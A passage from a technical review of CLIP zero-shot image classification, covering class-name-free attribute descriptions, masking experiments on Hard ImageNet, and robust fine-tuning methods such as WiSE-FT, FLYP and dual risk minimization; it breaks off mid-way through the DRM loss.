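The example is sound, but the explanation doesn't account for such a large drop in accuracy. Descriptors without the class name score only 15.50% on ImageNet's photographs, where most strawberries are red. If atypical images were the main problem, removing the name should also reduce accuracy most on the shifted sets. But the descriptors keep a slightly larger share of their accuracy on sketches (28%) than on ImageNet (26%), and both sets have all 1,000 classes. The larger problem therefore exists even without a shift. Either the phrases don't separate the classes, or CLIP can't match them to what is in the picture.

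### Choosing attributes by looking at images

To remedy this, Gare and colleagues propose repeating the attribute selection they tried with class names, this time on attributes alone. Both encoders stay fixed, and the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a pool of attribute phrases $a_1,\dots,a_m$, remove any that contain a class name, and compute the affinity of each phrase with each labeled image.
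2. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from these affinities. Its weight $w_{c,j}$ shows how strongly attribute $j$ points to class $c$.
3. For each class, keep the $k$ attributes with the largest weights. Call this set $\mathcal{A}_c$.
4. Give a new image $x$ to the class whose attributes have the highest mean affinity with it:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}_c}\langle f(x),g(a_j)\rangle .$$

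The method uses the labels and the linear classifier only to choose the words. It then classifies exactly as Menon and Vondrick's does, with a different list for each class. A variant multiplies each attribute's affinity by its weight, which makes little difference when the pool is large.

The next table shows accuracy without class names. The "larger pool" combines the vocabularies of two visual attribute datasets, VAW and LSA. In the rows without a cap, each class keeps its whole ranked list of attributes instead of five. The attributes in these rows are also weighted, and they are selected using 16 images per class.

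| Attributes for each class | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's descriptors, as written | 15.50 | 14.00 | 9.60 | 8.57 | 17.91 |
| Top 5 from GPT-3's pool | 19.40 | 17.00 | 10.57 | 9.80 | 19.49 |
| Top 5 from the larger pool | 23.80 | 20.80 | 14.40 | 11.83 | 28.20 |
| GPT-3's pool, no cap | 18.06 | 14.45 | 7.08 | 6.68 | 24.16 |
| Larger pool, no cap | 45.53 | 37.50 | 19.41 | 14.43 | 37.27 |

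The rise from 15.50% to 19.40% is the easiest result to interpret, since both rows draw on the same phrases. GPT-3 had written useful phrases but attached many of them to the wrong classes, or left them out where they applied. Gare and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that selection matters and vocabulary doesn't. Selecting from GPT-3's pool adds 3.9 points, while switching to the larger pool, with the same selection and no cap, adds 27.5.

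It's also debatable how far 45.53% reflects the meaning of the words. With no cap, a class's weight vector is a long sum of text vectors, with weights learned from labeled images, and it can approximate a classifier learned directly from the images, whatever the texts mean. In a control from the same study, Gare and colleagues trained linear classifiers on all of ImageNet, representing each image only by its affinities with 1,024 texts. Accuracy was 71.05% with real attributes and 65.37% with random strings, compared with 73.10% with the original image vectors. Affinities with arbitrary texts evidently preserve most of the information in an image vector. Real attributes had a similar advantage over random strings on sketches (30.36% against 24.26%) and a larger one on ImageNet-R (46.61% against 37.26%), which is some evidence that meaningful words carry over better to new styles. Real attributes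 may also have done better because the random strings had less varied vectors.

Ma and colleagues report an even larger gain from selection. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, descriptions assigned by a language model scored 11.65% without the class name, and descriptions selected with labeled images scored 50.10%. But the comparison appears to be unequal. Their method first uses the class names to narrow each image down to three candidate classes, then uses the descriptions only to choose among those three. Classifying by name alone is 61.87% accurate, so the correct class is among the three at least that often, and a random choice would score at least 20%. The language model's descriptions scored below this, so they were apparently used to choose among all 1,000 classes.

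With three candidates to choose from, the selected descriptions were less accurate than the class name, at 50.10% against 61.87% on ImageNet and 41.53% against 51.69% on birds. On textures the two tied at 43.09%, perhaps because a texture's name, such as "crosshatched", is already almost a description.

### One image per class

Selection needs few labeled images. With the larger pool and no cap, one image per class gives 23.17% accuracy on ImageNet without class names, which is higher than with GPT-3's descriptors. Accuracy rises steadily to 45.53% at 16 images per class.

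Gare and colleagues also compare their method with others that learn from a few images, mainly CoOp, which replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned by gradient descent. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50. The scores for selected attributes must come from prompts that include the class name, since accuracy with one image per class is only 23.17% without it.

| Labeled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
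|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attributes | 60.13 | 60.92 | 61.13 | 61.39 | 61.35 |
| CoOp | 57.15 | 57.81 | 59.99 | 61.56 | 62.95 |

With one image per class, selected attributes lead CoOp by 3 points, and choosing them takes under a minute, compared with 14 hours for CoOp. But CoOp is a weak baseline at this point, since its 57.15% is lower than the 58.18% that "a photo of a" scores with no labeled images. GPT-3's descriptors score 59.47% with the class name and no images, only 0.7 points below the selected attributes. CoOp is ahead from eight images per class on, because ranking a fixed list of words leaves little room to learn more.

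Attributes are more useful when the text encoder hasn't learned the class name. On iNaturalist, where the classes have scientific names such as "Cristidiscoidea", CLIP's accuracy with names was 3%. Replacing the names with attributes raised it to 7.25%, which is still very low. The attributes were chosen using a few images per class, from a pool of about 600 words that mostly describe people.

### Whether the gain survives distribution shift

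Gare and colleagues argue that attributes should come from the images to be classified, so attributes for sketches should be chosen from sketches. For the accuracy tables, however, they selected every class's attributes on ImageNet's training photographs and used the same lists on all the shifted sets. The strawberry's "heart-shaped" and "dotted" came from a separate illustration, in which they did select on sketches. The tables therefore measure how well attributes chosen from photographs transfer to other kinds of image, not whether the proposed remedy for shift works. Testing that remedy would require labeled images from the shifted set, which a user facing an unexpected shift doesn't have.

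With five attributes per class, selecting attributes from GPT-3's pool raises accuracy on ImageNet and all four shifted sets. The gain is 3.9 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on ImageNet-V2, but only 1.0 on sketches, 1.2 on ImageNet-A and 1.6 on ImageNet-R. By the formula for small changes, effective robustness on sketches rises only if standard models gain less than 0.25 points on sketches for each point they gain on ImageNet.

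Without the cap, selecting from GPT-3's pool still beats the unselected descriptors on ImageNet, at 18.06% against 15.50%, and by over 6 points on ImageNet-R. But the selected attributes, which were fitted to photographs, do worse than the unselected phrases, which were written without any images, on sketches (7.08% against 9.60%) and ImageNet-A (6.68% against 8.57%). The gain therefore holds under distribution shift for the five-attribute lists but not for the method in general.

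The larger pool allows a comparison at nearly equal ID accuracy.

| Larger pool, no class names | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 attributes | 23.80 | 20.80 | 14.40 | 11.83 | 28.20 |
| No cap, one image per class | 23.17 | 19.54 | 10.41 | 10.00 | 25.77 |

The two versions differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet but by 4.0 on sketches, so the short lists are more robust. A long list ranked from a single photograph probably picks up that photograph's background and colors, which don't help classify a drawing. Going from 1 to 16 images per class adds 22.4 points on ImageNet, but only 9.0 on sketches and 4.4 on ImageNet-A. All of these results come from one small encoder from 2021, and the same pattern may not hold for current ones.

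### Training CLIP on descriptions without names

CLIP may do badly without class names because its training captions usually name things and seldom describe them in detail. If so, training on descriptions should help. Baron and colleagues tested this with 4,700 classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet's classes come, leaving out every class in their six test datasets. They paired 50 images of each class with 10 generated sentences that describe the class without naming it, and continued CLIP's contrastive training on these pairs. Each batch contained at most one pair per class, so that no caption was treated as a mismatch for another image of the same class.

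With ViT-L/14, average accuracy without names over the six datasets rose from 32.8% to 39.0% for full sentences and from 13.3% to 27.7% for short phrases. On flowers, accuracy with short phrases rose from 5.6% to 30.0%. Accuracy on cars improved least, from 7.6% to 9.3%, which fits the training data, where about 90% of the classes were animals and plants. Accuracy on birds rose steadily as the researchers added training classes, but going from 20 to 40 images per class made little difference. This suggests that many different descriptions matter more than many pictures.

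The same kind of training improved the recognition of single attributes. On PACO, a dataset that labels the color, material, pattern and reflectance of object parts, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 43.1%. Baron and colleagues then added a layer that combines the whole image with four enlarged quarters of it, which raised accuracy to 49.8%. But the layer hardly changed accuracy at classifying objects by description, so seeing parts more clearly wasn't enough to identify the class. The six classification datasets contain ordinary photographs, which leaves open whether any of these gains would carry over to sketches or art.

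Models built for one domain keep much more of their accuracy. Qu and colleagues trained a network to align image regions with descriptions sorted by attribute, such as shape, color and habitat. Removing the names lowered its score from 57.2 to 50.4 on birds and from 67.8 to 58.2 on flowers. These scores are not comparable with CLIP's, because the network had trained on labeled images of most of the bird species, and each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained classes ($S$) and new classes ($U$),

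$$H=\frac{2US}{U+S}.$$

Even so, a score of 50.4 implies that accuracy on new bird species was at least 33.7%, which is what it would be if $S$ were 100%. CuPL's sentences without class names scored 16.1% on birds. A model can therefore learn to use descriptions of species it has never seen, at least after training on similar ones. Some of that ability may depend on backgrounds, since the descriptions included habitat.

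The evidence is less direct for general-purpose encoders trained on long captions. In *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on detailed captions averaging about 300 tokens, together with pairs of images that differ by one edit, such as the color of a bow tie. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on MMVP, a test of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse, from 18.5% to 30.4%. They didn't test classification without class names. With names, the effect was small and mixed. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.3% on ImageNet and from 59.6% to 61.0% on sketches, but fell from 70.8% to 67.7% on ImageNet-A. Applied to SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, the same training raised the MMVP score only from 35.6% to 36.3%.

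Fine-tuning CLIP on long captions can also lower its zero-shot accuracy. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports an average drop of nearly 4 points from plain fine-tuning, with an especially poor score on aircraft types. Its method, which adds specialized sub-networks and controls how much they contribute, reduced the drop to under one point.

Generative models that take images as input can also classify by description, and they process the text and image together instead of comparing separately computed vectors. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on repeated multiple-choice questions about described classes. When class names were left out, descriptions with more detailed attributes gave higher accuracy than older ones, including Menon and Vondrick's for food. Adding the names raised accuracy on every dataset and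 narrowed the gap between the two sets of descriptions.

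## Editing images to see what each prompt responds to

Descriptions without class names give low accuracy, but they might still respond to the right part of an image. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing the object or the background from photographs and measuring how each text's affinity with the image changed. Their result is the most direct evidence that descriptions respond to core features better than class names do.

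### Removing the object or the background

The experiment needs images with masks marking exactly which pixels belong to the object. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides such masks for 15 ImageNet classes, chosen for their very strong spurious cues. Spurious cues are features that often appear with an object but don't define it, such as the snow around a pair of skis.

Li and colleagues compared default prompts, such as "An image of balance beam", with GPT-4 descriptions that leave out the class name, such as "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground." The table shows the average affinity between an image and the text for its correct class, over 19,097 images.

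| Text for the correct class | Original image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.3473 | 0.2393 (−31.1%) | 0.3407 (−1.9%) |
| Description without the name | 0.2660 | 0.2387 (−10.3%) | 0.1180 (−55.6%) |

Removing the balance beam from one photograph raised the default prompt's affinity from 0.367 to 0.395 and lowered the description's from 0.286 to 0.123.

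Li and colleagues reason that core features belong to the object, so a text that tracks them should lose affinity when the object disappears and keep most of it when the background does. The descriptions behave this way, and the default prompts do the opposite. The researchers conclude that affinity with a description reliably indicates core features, and they use it to guide fine-tuning.

The pattern also holds in absolute terms. Removing the object lowers the score by 0.007 for the default prompt and 0.148 for the description, while removing the background lowers it by 0.108 and 0.027, respectively. A likely reason is that CLIP learned class names from captions of whole photographs. If pictures captioned "balance beam" usually show a gymnast in a gym, CLIP learns to treat the gymnast and the gym as evidence for the name too.

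### Problems with cut-out images

A photograph with a hole in it, or an object on an empty canvas, is unlike most of CLIP's training images, and affinity could fall for that reason alone. This unfamiliarity can't explain the whole result, because the same edited images produced opposite patterns for the two kinds of text, but it could affect one kind more than the other. Measuring each edited image's affinity with texts for the wrong classes would have provided a control.

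Cutting an object out of an image can also leave information about it behind. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained separate classifiers on full images, on objects alone and on backgrounds with the object cut out. On Hard ImageNet, they found many images that the full-image classifier got wrong and both of the others got right. They suggest that the cut-out reveals the object's position and outline. If CLIP can recognize a balance beam from a hole of that shape, the default prompt's affinity may stay high partly because of the outline. Li and colleagues don't say how they filled the removed pixels, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

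*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) tested a gentler edit. It kept the most prominent region of each ImageNet image and blurred the rest, to avoid unusual images. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.4%, and the loss across five CLIP models was between 2.0 and 4.1 points. This seems mild next to a 31% drop in affinity, but blurring leaves colors and the rough layout in place. The prominent region also only roughly approximates the object. With ViT-B/16, a box around it matched the labeled object box in only about 55% of images.

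The choice of classes probably makes the contrast in the masking study larger than usual. Moayeri and colleagues found that the objects in Hard ImageNet are less centered and take up much less of the image than objects in a comparison set of ordinary classes. Removing the background therefore removes most of the picture. With 19,097 images, the averages for these 15 classes should be precise, but classes chosen for their misleading surroundings are weak evidence about the other 985 ImageNet classes.

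Swapping backgrounds avoids several of these problems. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of images from ImageNet-9, a dataset that groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories. Each pair shows the same object, with the same pixels, position and size, on two backgrounds, one from the object's own category and one chosen without regard to category. The paper also uses a third version with no natural background to check whether the result depends on the particular replacement. The same design could compare default prompts with descriptions, but it wouldn't test whether a description separates similar classes, because the nine categories would be too easy to tell apart.

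### Affinity is not margin

The masking study measured only the affinity with the correct text. Whether the classifier is right depends on the margin, which is how far that affinity exceeds the best rival's:

$$m(x)=A(x,t_y)-\max_{y'\neq y}A(x,t_{y'}).$$

The prediction is correct when the margin $m(x)$ is positive. If the object raises the affinity of the correct text and of its closest rival by the same amount, the margin doesn't change.

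Two of the descriptions from the study show how this can happen. The description of the horizontal bar in gymnastics, "Long metal or wood bar held up by upright supports", also fits most balance beams. Suppose an image of a balance beam has the following affinities. The numbers are hypothetical, but those for the correct texts are close to the study's averages.

| Text | Original image | Background removed | Object removed |
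|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, balance beam | 0.350 | 0.240 | 0.343 |
| Default prompt, horizontal bar | 0.310 | 0.215 | 0.308 |
| *Margin with default prompts* | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| Description, balance beam | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.118 |
| Description, horizontal bar | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.117 |
| *Margin with descriptions* | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.001 |

The correct description loses 56% of its affinity when the beam is removed, just as in the study, but the rival description loses slightly more. On the original image, the descriptions give the wrong answer. With only these two classes and a temperature of 0.01, the probability of "balance beam" is 38% with descriptions and 98% with default prompts. But with default prompts, the classifier still predicts "balance beam" when the beam is gone, and it might also wrongly label some other object in a gym a balance beam.

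Descriptions can track the object and still classify poorly without the class name. The beam's description responds strongly to any long, raised bar, so it would easily rule out a dog. But choosing between two kinds of bar depends on score differences of perhaps 0.01, and a description whose score falls by 0.15 when the object is removed may still fail to tell the two apart.

Li and colleagues also found that images usually have too much affinity with the descriptions of classes they don't show. The unwanted affinity also varies between classes, which makes the resulting probabilities unreliable, so Li and colleagues rescale the affinities before using them in training.

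The distinction also changes how to read their check on GPT-4's consistency. They had it write three descriptions for each animal class in iWildCam and found that the affinities had a standard deviation of 0.0061, which they call very small compared with the mean affinity of 0.2659. At a temperature of 0.01, however, 0.0061 is 0.6 logits. If two classes' descriptions vary independently, the difference between their logits has a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is enough to reverse a close decision like the one in the table.

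### Which errors a fuller name corrects

Instead of editing the image, one can look for the features inside the model that produce a wrong match. *From What to How* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image vector as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. Many components correspond to something recognizable, such as a color or a logo. If $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$ in an image, its contribution to the affinity $A$ is approximately

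$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial a_j}.$$

The researchers looked at images that scored high for the wrong class and flagged components that contributed far more than they normally do for that class. After a manual review, they counted 76 failures from ambiguous names, 78 from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", 21 from text visible in the image and 57 from misleading visual cues.

They then tested whether better prompts separate true images of the class from the misleading ones. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true image has a higher affinity with the prompt than a randomly chosen misleading one. The baseline prompt was the first name in ImageNet's label for the class. The table shows the change in AUC, with standard errors.

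| Type of failure | Three templates | Full label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound names | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Misleading visual cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

The study's "extended descriptions" are the full labels, which mainly list other names for the class, as in "cougar, puma, catamount". The extra names help when the first name is ambiguous. Longer prompts may also help with text in the image because a single matching word makes up less of the prompt. Neither the extra names nor the added length reduces the effect of misleading visual cues, and the standard errors are small enough that a gain like the one for ambiguous names is unlikely.

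Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors handle ambiguity and text in images better than prompts do, but they handle misleading visual cues worse. A linear classifier never has to interpret a class name, but it can learn coincidences in ImageNet's labeled images. The comparison on visual cues may be somewhat unfair to linear classifiers, since 50 of the cues came from an earlier list of artifacts specific to ImageNet.

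None of this tests visual descriptions or measures OOD accuracy. All the images come from ImageNet, and the researchers selected the misleading ones because CLIP had scored them too high. AUC also compares two images for one text, whereas a classifier compares many texts for one image, so a higher AUC doesn't necessarily produce a larger margin.

### Errors traced to regions of the image

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, asked how many of CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Their method groups similar patches of an image into regions, then blocks the image encoder's attention to each region in turn. The more the affinity falls, the more important the region is. For each wrong prediction, they compared the resulting importance map with a mask of the object. If the map pointed to the object, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look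 alike.

On ImageNet, the background caused 9.1% of ViT-B/16's errors, while confusion between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, caused 46.6%. The pattern was similar on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs divided into common and rare backgrounds. The background caused about the same share of errors in both groups, 6.2% for common backgrounds and 7.3% for rare ones, even though the overall error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a different edit, graying out the background and cropping to the animal, and still found an accuracy gap between the two groups, so backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gap.

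Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes on 20 new backgrounds each. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, yet the background drove only 15.6% of the errors on these images. The importance maps may therefore miss some of the background's effect. They may show what produced the affinity with the predicted class, but not what produced its margin over the true class. For example, the chimpanzee may supply most of the affinity with "siamang" while a forest behind it supplies the small difference that decides the answer. Side effects of the image editing could also explain part of the drop.

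Newer models are more accurate on COVAR, but the background's share of their errors is not clearly smaller. The best overall of the 18 models tested, a ViT-H trained on five billion filtered image–text pairs, scored 65.2% on the new backgrounds, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The background caused 15.9% of the ViT-H's errors. When the object was made smaller, the two models' accuracy fell to 39.3% and 25.0% respectively, and the background's share of errors roughly doubled for both.

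The benchmark measures accuracy under a shift, but only with class labels as prompts, so it can't show whether descriptions would do better. Agarwal and colleagues merely suggest that detailed descriptions of each category may help. Judging by their error counts, such descriptions would have to separate similar classes, the task on which descriptions without names do worst.

Ignoring the background can also cause errors. Janouskova and colleagues found that CLIP recognized a car in the full photograph but mistook it for a plug when they cropped the image to the object. CLIP mistook an apple for a tennis ball in the full photograph but identified it correctly in the crop. Classifying both versions and keeping the more confident answer improved several CLIP-style models, including SigLIP 2, on every dataset they tried. However, on general datasets such as ImageNet, they used the object's true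 label to locate it, which a user wouldn't have.

### Matching descriptors to parts of the object

Sammani and Deligiannis examined whether CLIP's two encoders associate a class with the same attributes. They divided the prominent region of each image into parts and matched each part to descriptors from a pool of 4,229, none of which included class names. Separately, they used the text encoder to find the descriptors closest to the predicted class name. They then estimated how much information the two encoders share using mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, and tracked how the estimate fell as they removed descriptors one at a time. Within each model family, models with higher scores generally had higher ImageNet accuracy.

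They also used the matched descriptors as prompts. For each predicted class, they took the two most similar classes and added descriptors they had matched to parts of those classes' images. This raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 67.9% to 70.3%, and the gains across seven CLIP models ranged from about 2 to 3.8 points. However, the descriptors came from the validation images used to measure accuracy, and the researchers left out descriptors for classes where the descriptors added noise, so the gain is probably larger than it would be on new images.

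Changing the request or the language model used to write the descriptors had much less effect. ViT-B/16's accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 68.6% across four requests and several language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All of these results are for ImageNet's validation set, so they don't show whether descriptors matched to visible parts would help more or less on sketches, art or unfamiliar backgrounds.

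## Fine-tuning with concept descriptions through dual risk minimization

Li and colleagues measured how descriptions respond to objects because they wanted to use descriptions in training. Their method, dual risk minimization (DRM), fine-tunes a CLIP-style model with two losses. One uses default prompts and ordinary labels, and the other uses descriptions without class names and soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. In 2024, DRM reached higher out-of-distribution scores than earlier fine-tuning methods on ImageNet, iWildCam and FMoW. On ImageNet, a much simpler method, averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, gives most of the same benefit. The gains on the other two datasets are larger and harder to attribute to other causes, but the experiments don't fully show that the meaning of the descriptions causes them.

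### Why fine-tuning can lower accuracy under shift

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the average loss on the training images, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A model can lower this loss by using any feature that predicts the label in the training set, even if the feature doesn't predict it elsewhere. In iWildCam, for example, each camera stays in one place, so a model can learn to associate a certain clearing with a certain species. This helps with new photographs from the same camera but not with photographs from a new location.

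*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) identifies a second problem, which can arise even when the original features are good. Suppose a simple network turns an image $x$ into features $Bx$ and then into a score $v^\top Bx$. One training step on an image $x_i$, with error $e_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes the features of any other image $x$ by

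$$\Delta(Bx)=-\eta\,e_i\,v\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The change is proportional to $x_i^\top x$, which measures how similar the two images are. Training therefore changes the features of images like those in the training set but barely changes the features of very different images. It also adjusts the last layer, $v$, to the changed features, so $v$ no longer fits the features that stayed almost the same. The paper's remedy, LP-FT, trains the last layer alone first, so the errors $e_i$ are already small when the features start to change.

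Whether fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy depends on how good the zero-shot model was. In *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), Goyal, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 the standard way, with a new last layer on top of the image encoder. Average accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets fell from 58.7% to 54.8%, while LP-FT raised it to 60.5%. On iWildCam, where the zero-shot model barely worked, standard fine-tuning raised the OOD score from 11.0 to 35.0.

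### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that ID accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness fine-tuning has destroyed. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points. Their method, WiSE-FT, makes this choice matter less. It fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

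$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the zero-shot model's weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned model's. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single model, so running it takes no extra compute.

With ViT-L/14@336, a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models with $\alpha=0.5$ gave better results than either model, with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets.

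Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model is more confident under shift, so the average tends to follow whichever model handles the case better.

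### Keeping the text encoder as the classifier

Goyal and colleagues proposed a different change, called FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"). Instead of adding a new last layer, FLYP continues CLIP's original contrastive training on the labeled images. Each image $x_i$ in a batch of $B$ gets a default prompt for its class as its caption, $t_i$, and the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{A(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{A(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{A(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{A(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

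The first term compares one image with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares one caption with all the images. Training updates both encoders. At test time, the fine-tuned text encoder turns the prompts into class weights, as in a zero-shot classifier.

If a batch contains two cougars, this loss treats the second cougar's caption as wrong for the first one, although the captions may be identical. Yet removing these false mismatches lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class medical dataset. On iWildCam, replacing the contrastive loss with ordinary cross-entropy, while still training both encoders, lowered scores by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD. Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points. On ImageNet, FLYP did equally well with one template and with 80. Goyal and colleagues attribute FLYP's gains to matching the original training procedure, though they can't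 explain why this helps.

FLYP outperforms standard fine-tuning in some comparisons but not others. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, it beat standard fine-tuning by 1.2 points ID and 5.4 points OOD. But in a 2026 comparison using the smaller ViT-B/32, *The Geometry of Robustness* reports 72.15% ID and 55.32% OOD for FLYP, against 74.86% and 56.59% for standard fine-tuning. Every method in that comparison used the same prompts and training schedule, which may not have suited FLYP.

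### From the worst case to a second loss

FLYP and WiSE-FT both keep the model closer to what it knew before, without distinguishing useful knowledge from misleading associations. Li and colleagues want to preserve core features in particular. They start from a model of how images and labels arise:

$$X=h_X(X_c,X_n,\varepsilon),\qquad Y=h_Y(X_c).$$

An image $X$ is a function $h_X$ of core features $X_c$, non-core features $X_n$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, while its label $Y$ is a function $h_Y$ of the core features alone. Both functions are the same in every domain, where a domain is a source of images, such as a set of camera locations. The strength of the association between core and non-core features can differ between domains. For example, skis usually appear with snow in holiday photographs, but not in photographs taken in a shop.

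A model that ignored everything except core features would avoid being misled by the missing snow. But it would do badly on photographs where deep snow hides the skis, since the snow is then the best clue. Li and colleagues therefore want good average performance and an acceptable worst case. With $R_d(\theta)$ as the average loss in domain $d$, and $s$ as the training domain, their goal is

$$\min_\theta R_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{d}R_d(\theta)\le\kappa .$$

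The constraint says that the loss may not exceed $\kappa$ in any domain. A standard step in optimization turns such a constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; R_s(\theta)+\lambda\max_d R_d(\theta).$$

Li and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution for a suitable $\lambda$, using the convexity of the loss in the predicted probabilities. However, a neural network can't produce every possible set of predictions, and its loss is not convex in its weights, so the proof is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee about real models.

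The penalty is also impossible to compute, because the user has images from only one domain. Li and colleagues argue that a diverse enough set of domains will always include some where a given non-core feature misleads, so the model with the best worst case must rely on core features alone. Let $p_c(y\mid x)$ be the best possible prediction from the core features of image $x$. They replace the worst-case loss with the average loss against these predictions on the $N$ training images:

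$$R_s^c(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y}p_c(y\mid x_i)\,\log\hat p_\theta(y\mid x_i).$$

The final objective is $R_s+\lambda R_s^c$. This replacement is a plausible heuristic, but it does not bound the worst case. A low $R_s^c$ means the model's outputs match those of an ideal core-feature classifier on the training images. The model could still use the background to produce some of these outputs, if the background predicts how visible the object is.

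### Turning descriptions into soft labels

The remaining problem is to estimate $p_c$. In the masking study, the affinity between an image and its class description fell sharply when the object was masked, so Li and colleagues estimate $p_c$ from the original CLIP model's affinities with the descriptions. They can't simply put these affinities through a softmax, because images also have unwanted and uneven affinities with the descriptions of other classes.

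To correct for this, they rescale the scores of each class separately. Let $\xi(x,y)=e^{A(x,t_y)/\tau}$, where $t_y$ is the description of class $y$. Among the training images of that class, let $m_y$ be the lowest value of $\xi$ and $M_y$ the highest. The normalized score is

$$\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\xi(x,y)-m_y}{M_y-m_y}.$$

The training image that best matches its own class description gets a score of 1, and the worst match gets 0. The soft label gives the true class $y_x$ its normalized score and divides the rest among the other classes:

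$$\tilde p_c(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\gamma(x,y_x), & y=y_x,\\[4pt] \big[1-\gamma(x,y_x)\big]\dfrac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sum_{y'\ne y_x}\gamma(x,y')}, & y\ne y_x.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cougar has normalized scores of 0.7 for cougar, 0.2 for ocelot and 0.6 for jaguar. Cougar keeps its 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is split between the other two classes in proportion to their scores. Ocelot gets $0.3\times 0.2/0.8=0.075$ and jaguar gets $0.3\times 0.6/0.8=0.225$. Dividing all three scores by their sum would have given cougar only 0.467, so the formula uses the true label as well as the descriptions.

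The soft label penalizes overconfidence. If the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.075 and 0.225, the loss for this image is 0.78, the lowest possible. If the model gives cougar 99% and splits the rest evenly, the loss rises to 1.60, even though cougar is correct. With an ordinary one-hot label, which puts all the probability on the true class, the same prediction would have a loss close to zero.

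The formula can also produce labels that give the most weight to a wrong class. If a cougar image has normalized scores of 0.3 for cougar, 0.1 for ocelot and 0.9 for jaguar, its label gives jaguar 0.63 and cougar 0.3. Low scores for the true class may be common, because the exponential magnifies small differences in affinity. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, an image whose affinity is 0.02 below the best match in its class gets a normalized score of at most about 0.14. One unusually good match can therefore lower the scores of all the other images in its class. With such low scores in the labels, the second loss alone would probably train a rather uncertain classifier.

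The method computes the soft labels once, before fine-tuning, with the original CLIP weights. The second loss therefore also pulls the fine-tuned model toward the original model's predictions. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own earlier predictions.

### Two classifiers in one model

DRM uses default prompts (df) for the main loss and concept descriptions (cd) for the second. In its basic form, the loss over $N$ training images is

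$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log\hat p_\theta^{\,\text{df}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\lambda\sum_{y}\tilde p_c(y\mid x_i)\log\hat p_\theta^{\,\text{cd}}(y\mid x_i)\Big].$$

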